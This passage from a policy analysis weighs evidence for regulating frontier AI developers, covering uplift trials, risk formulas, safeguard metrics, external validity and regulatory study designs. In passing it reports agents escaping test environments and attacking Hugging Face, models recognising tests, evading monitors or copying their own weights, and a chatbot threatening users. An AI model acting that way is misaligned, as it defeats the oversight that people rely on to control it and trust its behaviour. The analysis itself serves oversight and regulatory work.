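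A laboratory trial produced less alarming results. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those who could use AI models completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI.

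The two results are compatible, because a good written plan does not give someone laboratory skills. But a legal limit on uplift might have led to opposite decisions depending on which kind of trial it required. The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger, but by the time Active Site published its results in 2026, developers had already released more capable models.

A company could also influence the result without falsifying anything. It could give the comparison group excellent textbooks, recruit people who are bad at using AI, or stop the trial before the model's help made much difference. To prevent this, a regulator could specify the method in advance and have an outside group run the trial. In cybersecurity, even AISI's latest evaluation did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

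### Numerical risk limits

A regulator could instead limit the probability of a catastrophe, as Campos and colleagues recommend, and let each developer show that its model stays below the limit. The developer would have to multiply several uncertain quantities. Suppose the law allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. A simple estimate would be

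*R* = *n* × *b* × *u* × *c*

Here *n* is the number of people who seriously try to use the model for such an attack each year, and *b* is the chance that one of them gets past its safeguards. The chance that the model's help then makes the difference between failing and making a working weapon is *u*, and *c* is the chance that the person goes on to carry out the attack. If *n* is 10, *b* is 2 percent, *u* is 1 percent and *c* is 10 percent, the result is

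10 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002

That is 1 in 5,000, well within the limit. (The formula strictly gives the expected number of attacks, which is almost the same as the probability when both are this small.) But uplift is hard to measure, so the table shows the results with *u* ten times lower and ten times higher, and everything else unchanged.

| Chance that the model's help makes the difference (*u*) | Yearly risk | Within the limit of 1 in 1,000? |
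|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | Yes |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 1 in 500 | No |

The developer may release the model if the limit applies to its central estimate, but not if the whole plausible range must be below the limit. The choice between these rules matters more here than the precise limit.

A good uplift trial could narrow the range. With these inputs, the model exceeds the limit only if *u* is above 5 percent. If about 60 novices used the model in a realistic trial and none succeeded, researchers could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate for people like them was below 5 percent. But real attackers might be more skilled or persistent, and no trial can measure how many people will try or how many the police will stop.

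The calculation also assumes that the chances are independent. But someone clever enough to get past the safeguards is probably also better at using the model's help, so the true risk could be higher.

A company could easily game a risk estimate that multiplies four inputs. If its honest estimate was 1 in 500, it could halve every input, which might still look plausible, and report 1 in 8,000. A new model or a new way of getting past safeguards could also make the estimate obsolete. Aviation regulators can check their models of failure against many flights, but AI developers have no record of comparable catastrophes to check theirs against.

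### Measures of safeguards

Inspectors can measure many safeguards without first deciding how dangerous a model is, and some figures already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. The table compares four possible safeguard measures.

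| Measure | How an inspector could obtain it | How a company could game it | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to patch a serious security flaw | Compare the dates of discovery and repair | Start the clock late or label the flaw minor | Faster attacks |
| Share of staff with access to model weights | Count the accounts with permission | Hire more staff without removing anyone's access | AI agents that need access too |
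| Share of agents' actions under monitoring | Compare the agents' logs with the monitor's | Use a weak monitor that covers everything | Models better at evading monitors |
| Share of research computing power spent on safety | Read the allocation records | Relabel ordinary research as safety work | Changes in how much computing power safety research needs |

Time to patch is probably the best of these because unpatched flaws directly help attackers. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to patch flaws within hours, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. A law should measure the slowest repairs as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. It should also allow for emergencies in which a hasty patch would break something important.

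For access to weights, a count is better than a share. If 20 of a company's 2,000 employees have access and the company hires another 2,000, the share falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, although the same 20 people could still steal the weights. The count must also include AI agents, because a limit that covered only people could miss most of the accounts. Anthropic reported more than 30,000 research and engineering agents operating at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

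Monitoring figures can be harder to interpret. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, which could mean the agents rarely misbehaved or the monitors missed much of their misbehavior. Outside tests with known violations could help distinguish the two. Monitoring coverage is still a useful minimum, because monitors cannot catch violations in activity they do not check.

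The share of computing power used for safety research is a weaker measure. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted 6 percent of its AI research computing power to safety, but it pointed out that safety research often needs less than training large models does. A legal minimum might lead companies to run wasteful experiments. The figure also depends on what counts as safety work, since a better method for controlling a model may also make it more useful to customers.

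Some measures can remain unreliable even with internal access. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

### Which duties can use metrics now

Governments can already set numerical requirements for actions that leave clear records. These include deadlines for patching and incident reports, limits on how many accounts can reach model weights, minimum monitoring coverage and a minimum number of days for outside testing. Inspectors still need access to the records, and regulators need to revise the figures as attacks and models change. Meeting these requirements would not prove that a developer is safe, but most of them would make specific failures less likely or easier to detect.

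Compute can help identify which companies to regulate, preferably alongside a measure such as research spending, but regulators should not use it to exempt smaller models from scrutiny. If a model completes a dangerous task in a capability test, a law can reasonably require stronger safeguards, but a failed attempt should not count as proof that the model is safe.

Uplift trials and numerical risk estimates are not yet reliable enough for regulators to use them as the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. A law could still require developers to run the trials and produce the estimates, publish the range of results where security allows, and explain which assumptions matter most. Regulators could then challenge those assumptions instead of treating a single figure as a pass or fail.

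A comprehensive framework that relies on capability thresholds has the same problems. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can develop working attacks of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether a simulated network is similar enough to a real one. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A framework can let the company respond to that uncertainty with extra precautions, as OpenAI did by testing its safeguards more heavily, but the company decides how cautious to be unless a regulator can overrule it.

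## Whether findings from other fields apply to AI developers

Frontier developers are too few and too new for anyone to compare how often they cause catastrophes under different rules. Most of the evidence for either approach therefore comes from hospitals, factories and other organisations. Applying this evidence to AI requires claiming both that a policy caused the result where researchers studied it and that it would have a similar effect in an AI company.

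A study may provide strong evidence that a policy worked, yet little evidence about AI developers, and a study of an AI developer may not show whether its policy had any effect. California's random inspections very probably reduced injuries, but the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic comes from inside a frontier developer, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without its policy.

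Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, compare this kind of reasoning to a towing chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. They complain that the usual guides rank studies by rigour but leave policymakers to guess whether the results apply to their own situation. Medicine has the same problem. *Randomised trials in context* explains that a good trial shows a treatment helped some of the people in it, but doctors need further evidence that it will help other patients.

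### The transport formula

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) derive mathematical conditions under which researchers can apply a result from one population to another. They observe that researchers usually list "threats" to applying results this way and seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, partly because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

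Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, researchers can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the number of New Yorkers in that group:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment or policy, and do(x) means that someone imposes it, rather than people or firms choosing it themselves. The outcome is y, and z is a characteristic that changes how well the policy works, such as age. P stands for probabilities in the population that researchers studied, and P* for those in the new population. Σ means adding up the results for every value of z.

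Suppose a safety rule cuts accidents by 30 percent at firms that inspectors visit and has no effect at other firms. Without the rule, every firm has a 10 percent chance of an accident each year. Inspectors visit most firms in the industry researchers studied, but would visit few in the industry where a legislator wants to apply the rule.

| | Industry studied | New industry |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that inspectors visit | 80% | 20% |
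| Chance of an accident under the rule | 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 10% = 7.6% | 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 10% = 9.4% |
| Average reduction | 24% | 6% |

Even if the study were perfect, a legislator who expected a 24 percent reduction in the new industry would be wrong by a factor of four.

### When the formula fails

Inspectors could easily visit all of the dozen or so frontier developers, so the formula would predict the full 30 percent reduction for AI. That prediction assumes that visiting an AI company does as much good as visiting a factory, but an inspector who can spot an unguarded saw may not recognise a weak monitor. The formula corrects for how common each kind of firm is, but not for a policy that works differently on the same kind of firm. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if two populations might differ in every mechanism, experiments on one reveal nothing about the other.

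The formula can also mislead when z is only a proxy for what matters. In another of their examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers score higher because they are older, the treatment may affect them differently. If they score higher only because they learn languages younger, the treatment will work as it did in Los Angeles. The data can look the same either way. Similarly, a rule might work best in factories with large safety teams because those teams have their managers' support, but an AI company could have an equally large team whose managers refuse its requests for computing power.

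The formula can also give the wrong answer if the policy changes z. Suppose the new law also pays for more inspectors, who then visit 60 percent of firms instead of 20. The average reduction would be 18 percent, but the formula would give 6. The correct weights are the shares of firms visited once the law is in force, which nobody can observe in advance.

### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the other conditions that must be present for a policy to work. In *Knowing what we are talking about* (Cartwright, 2013), she argues that a result from one place is evidence about another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both places and at least some people or organisations in the new place have all the support factors it needs.

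Cartwright and Stegenga illustrate this with an industrial magnet. Centuries of science confirm that such magnets lift iron, but anyone hiring one to clear a pile of rubbish should first check what the rubbish is made of.

For example, smaller school classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but the same policy failed in California, as LSE (2012) recounts. California introduced it statewide very quickly and had to hire many new teachers at once, so the quality of teaching fell. Good teaching was a support factor that California's rollout removed.

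Outside audits of AI developers could fail for the same reason. A careful evaluation by a few experienced people might find serious problems at one company. If a law required the same evaluation at every developer within months, the evaluators would have to recruit much less experienced people, and the later evaluations might find little. The White House's demand that developers hire external auditors by 31 December carries this risk.

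A policy can also change how other people behave. Cyclists who wear helmets seem to have fewer head injuries, yet injuries did not clearly fall in places that made helmets compulsory. Cartwright and Stegenga cite evidence that drivers leave less room for cyclists in helmets and that these cyclists take more risks, though they acknowledge flaws in the studies could explain part of the difference. Similarly, a hospital might give an AI model access to more of its systems because the model had passed a government test.

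The table applies Cartwright's test to some of the results from hospitals and industry. Few of the studies tested support factors directly, so the table lists the most plausible ones.

| Result | What it probably depended on | Whether frontier AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer catheter infections in Michigan | Known remedies, and infections common enough to count | For protecting weights, partly; for keeping control of a model, no |
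| Fewer deaths under England's four-hour limit | A recorded time for every patient, and managers who feared for their jobs | For deadlines on patches and reports, yes, if regulators enforce them |
| Lower toxic releases after pollution planning | Savings from using fewer chemicals | Partly: a secure company protects its own secrets, but a delayed release costs it money |
| Fewer injuries after some citations in California | Inspectors who looked beyond the written programme | Not under SB 53, which sends no inspectors |

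When a policy lacks a support factor, it is sometimes better to supply the factor than to abandon the policy. For example, California could hire inspectors for AI companies. But a legislature cannot supply a remedy for a model that resists control, because researchers have not found one.

### How AI developers differ from the organisations studied

Bennear's pollution study covered about 31,000 factories. Across that many, a rule that fails at many firms can still produce a worthwhile average improvement. With only twelve AI developers, a good average is little reassurance, especially if the rule fails at the company with the most dangerous model. The small number also helps, because a regulator can learn how each company works, which no agency could do for 31,000 factories.

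The possible harms are also much more unequal. One of ten developers might account for 80 percent of the expected harm because its models are far more capable. A rule that cuts harm by 30 percent at each of the other nine would then achieve an average reduction of 27 percent per company, but reduce total expected harm by only 6 percent. Similarly, a rule might eliminate hundreds of minor failures without affecting the rare failure that could kill thousands, particularly if the two have different causes.

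AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. Levine and colleagues could follow workplaces for years after an inspection because a machine guard does much the same job over that time. During a two-year study of a method for monitoring AI agents, new models might appear that can evade the method, and the study's average result would then not describe either the earlier or the later models well.

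Hospitals and factories sometimes gamed the rules, and AI companies may do so too. Some AI models also recognise tests and may behave differently during them, a problem that did not arise in the earlier studies. Even an honest developer with a competent inspector could therefore get a misleading result.

#### Rules that affect competitors

Most of the comparisons in other fields assume that a rule for one organisation does not affect the others. This is reasonable for two hospitals in different towns, but much less so for AI developers, which compete for the same customers, staff and investors.

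Suppose a rule covers one developer but not its rival, and each had ten serious incidents in the previous year. The table shows two ways the rival might respond.

| | The rival rushes to win customers | The rival copies the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at the regulated developer | 10 falls to 8 | 10 falls to 8 |
| Incidents at the rival | 10 rises to 11 | 10 falls to 9 |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | 3 fewer | 1 fewer |
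| Actual change in the total | 1 fewer | 3 fewer |

The method gives the wrong answer in both cases, in opposite directions. The tobacco studies may have had a similar problem if companies responded to strict rules in rich countries by moving their marketing to poorer ones. A rule that covers every developer at once would prevent some of this behaviour, but it would leave researchers with no comparison group.

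### What an absence of catastrophes shows

People sometimes take the lack of an AI catastrophe as evidence that the risk is low or that current policies work. To see how little it can show, suppose each developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that these chances are independent. The probability of no catastrophe in *n* developer-years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A developer-year is one developer operating for one year, so ten developers provide 20 in two years. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

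*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 developer-years, the answer is about 0.14, so a perfect record is still compatible with an annual risk of 14 percent per developer.

| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the annual risk per developer | Time needed with 12 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Under 2 years |
| 100 | 3% | About 8 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

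The true risk could be far below these limits. The calculation shows only what the record can rule out, and it overstates even that by assuming that the risk stays constant. Models are becoming more capable, so a safe year may be weak evidence that the next will be safe. Developers also use similar methods, and one new technique for getting past safeguards might work on all their models, so a year of data from twelve developers could provide little more information than a year from one.

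*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and says those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. By the same formula, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent per launch.

Comparing two policies is even harder. Suppose six developers follow focused requirements for ten years while six others follow a broad framework. If each developer's annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent under one approach and 0.5 percent under the other, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. There is about a 40 percent chance that neither group would have any, and a single catastrophe in either would be only weak evidence about which approach was better.

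### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power look like better models for AI than hospitals do, since a single failure in either can kill many people. Companies in both industries formed groups to improve safety. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from the two industries and argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI governance. They make recommendations for national regulators and for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

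The evidence from other fields includes regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. These sources are good for finding out how a scheme worked, but weaker for establishing whether it caused the improvement in safety. Aircraft became safer while engines, navigation and binding regulations were all improving, so the falling accident rate alone is not enough to determine how much the voluntary schemes contributed.

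Whether the lessons would apply to AI depends partly on how quickly each industry can learn from experience. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so in little more than a month they could complete the roughly three million safe flights needed to show that a fatal failure happens less than once in a million flights. The world's roughly 400 nuclear reactors need about seven and a half years to accumulate 3,000 reactor-years, and twelve AI developers would need 250 years to accumulate 3,000 developer-years. Nuclear power is therefore a closer comparison than aviation, although even nuclear regulators have much more experience to work with.

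Near-miss reporting is one aviation practice that might transfer to AI developers. It works when near misses are common and staff can recognise them and report them without being punished. AI developers do have near misses, as the escapes from test environments in July showed. But OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before they attacked Hugging Face, so AI companies may need better monitoring before they can learn much from a reporting scheme.

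Peer review among nuclear operators would be harder for AI developers to copy. Nuclear operators in different regions often do not compete for customers, and an accident at one plant can turn the public against all operators, so they have good reasons to help each other. AI developers also share a reputation to some extent, but they compete intensely and keep their methods secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence partly because the material could have sped up other developers' work. Independent evaluators could do the reviews instead of competitors, but they would lack the practical knowledge that comes from running a similar company.

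Findings about security rules are more likely to apply to AI developers. RAND examined seven American compliance regimes for security, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find models for frontier AI. Thieves use bribery, stolen passwords and careless staff against both chemical plants and AI companies, so many of the same defences should work. The comparison is weaker for a model that tries to copy its own weights, because chemical plants don't have to defend against deliberate action by the thing they are protecting. It is also easier to learn from case studies of these regimes how to write and enforce security rules than how many thefts the rules prevented.

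### The dispute over acting on thin evidence

Legislators might reasonably wait for better evidence if the evidence from AI is thin and the evidence from other fields transfers imperfectly. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, calling for an approach based on evidence and science. In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed preparatory work such as classifying the risks, studying how much AI adds to each one, and drafting responses for different conditions.

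Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and many of them work for AI companies or receive money from them. Policymakers who wait for this evidence will therefore neglect some risks more than others. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

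Critics accuse the 2024 article of not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to industry. The article was later updated with a general statement that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it does not answer the article's argument, which a researcher with no financial interest could also make.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. Their list of 15 objectives includes registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders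 assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

Both process rules and substantive rules can be focused or comprehensive. A duty to register a model is a focused process rule, while a duty to write a plan for all severe risks is a comprehensive one. A ban on releasing any model that can solve a particular hacking test would be a focused substantive rule.

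#### How far apart the two sides are

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, takes a broader view of evidence than his veto message did. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as observed harms, and notes that people could predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Its historical cases include the Morris worm, a program that infected 5 to 10 percent of computers on the internet in a day in 1988. Researchers had known about the weaknesses it exploited for years, but the early internet's designers had built the network for a small community of people who trusted each other.

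These cases need the same test as the hospital studies. Bommasani and colleagues chose them knowing how they had ended, and nobody can observe how the internet would have developed if its designers had put security first. The report acknowledges that no two technologies develop in the same way, and that AI companies may not share the tobacco industry's motives. Its cases on tobacco and fossil fuels are most useful for the mechanism they share. In both industries, companies knew much more about a danger than the public did, and the same is plainly true in AI.

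The report recommends public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. The list by Casper and colleagues includes all of these in some form, so the two sides largely agree on what to do first, but they differ in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues worry that opponents of regulation will use demands for research on marginal risk to delay action.

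The right policy depends largely on which mistakes a government could undo. Cartwright and Stegenga advise uncertain policymakers to avoid large changes that are hard to reverse. This advice favours reporting duties over, say, a permanent licensing system that protects the largest companies from competition. But a catastrophe is also irreversible, so caution doesn't always favour waiting. A temporary restriction on one especially dangerous model might be easier to reverse than the consequences of releasing it.

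Casper and colleagues are persuasive about light duties such as registration, where a mistake would mainly create unnecessary paperwork, but less so about more demanding ones. Requiring an independent assessment of every new model is also a process rule, but it would occupy scarce experts and could delay a useful product. Process rules produce evidence only if someone checks the documents. California's employers could satisfy most inspectors with a written safety programme that revealed nothing about how they worked. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose publishing redacted documents and letting courts compare a company's practices with those of its peers, but no country they examined had adopted the court comparison.

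### Studies that regulators could run

Existing differences between state laws will not provide a good experiment. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the same large companies operate in both states and will have to meet the shorter deadline anyway. Researchers cannot learn much by comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, since hardly any frontier developers are near it. They will get useful comparisons only if regulators build them into how they introduce and enforce the rules.

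#### Staggered start dates

A regulator could introduce a new duty in stages and choose at random which companies start first. For example, if it wanted developers to monitor more of their AI agents' actions, four companies could start in January, four in April and four in July, while an outside team ran the same tests at all twelve every month. The companies still waiting would show what was happening without the new duty, as the waiting hospitals did in Matching Michigan.

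Twelve companies are enough for such a study to detect a large effect. There are 34,650 ways to divide them into three groups of four, so researchers can calculate how often a random order would produce a result as strong as the one observed. With only four companies, two starting early and two late, there are six possible arrangements, so even the most favourable result would occur by chance one time in six.

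This design would not work well if the late companies copied the early ones. It would also be wrong to delay a safeguard that experts already know works. Staggering makes the most sense for duties whose benefits are uncertain, and a delay of a few months is easier to defend than one of several years.

#### Experiments inside companies

A developer could also randomly assign half of its own teams a new limit on what their agents can do without human approval, then compare how often agents in each half broke the company's rules. With thousands of agents, even a modest difference could show up in weeks. The developer would have to count violations the same way in both halves, because stricter monitoring in one would find more of them.

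The result would apply most directly to that company. If several developers with different models and working methods ran the same experiment and got similar results, regulators would have more reason to expect the limit to work elsewhere. If the results differed, researchers could look for the missing support factor.

#### Randomly timed audits

Announcing an audit months ahead gives the company time to prepare. A regulator could instead visit without warning on randomly chosen dates, then compare the company's records from the week of the visit with those from the weeks before and after. Hospital deaths fell during unannounced inspections and then returned to their earlier level. If an AI company's records showed a similar temporary improvement, that would suggest that staff can follow the rules but often don't when nobody is watching. The comparison would need records that the company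 could not alter afterwards, such as access logs sent automatically to the auditor.

The formula that shows how little a clean record on catastrophes proves is more useful for checking compliance with a rule, because an auditor can examine many more cases. If an auditor picks 300 copies of model weights at random and finds that two employees approved each one, as the rule requires, the true rate of violations is probably below 1 percent. That would be good evidence that the company follows the rule, but not that the rule prevents theft.

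#### Intermediate outcomes

Researchers could measure how long a company takes to detect a planted intruder, or what share of staged violations its monitors catch, rather than count catastrophes. They can repeat these tests as often as they like.

Doctors use similar substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. Pearl and Bareinboim use cholesterol to show what can go wrong with them. If a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the old relationship may not hold for people who take the new drugs. This is an example of Goodhart's law. If legislation sets a target for detecting intruders, companies could likewise learn to recognise planted intruders without improving their security. Researchers would have to vary the tests, keep some secret, and check whether companies that do well also have fewer serious incidents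 of other kinds.

The designs would answer different questions.

| Design | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered start dates | Whether a duty improves safeguards across companies | Small effects, and effects that spread to competitors |
| Experiments inside companies | Whether a particular safeguard changes what staff or agents do | Whether it would work at other developers |
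| Randomly timed audits | Whether a company follows its rules between visits | Whether the rules reduce risk |
| Intermediate outcomes | Whether defences against a known danger are improving | Dangers that nobody has thought to test |

All four need measurements taken before a duty begins. Almost half of the intensive care units in the Michigan project supplied no such measurements. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so the state has time to ask an outside team to measure how well developers follow their frameworks before the audits start.
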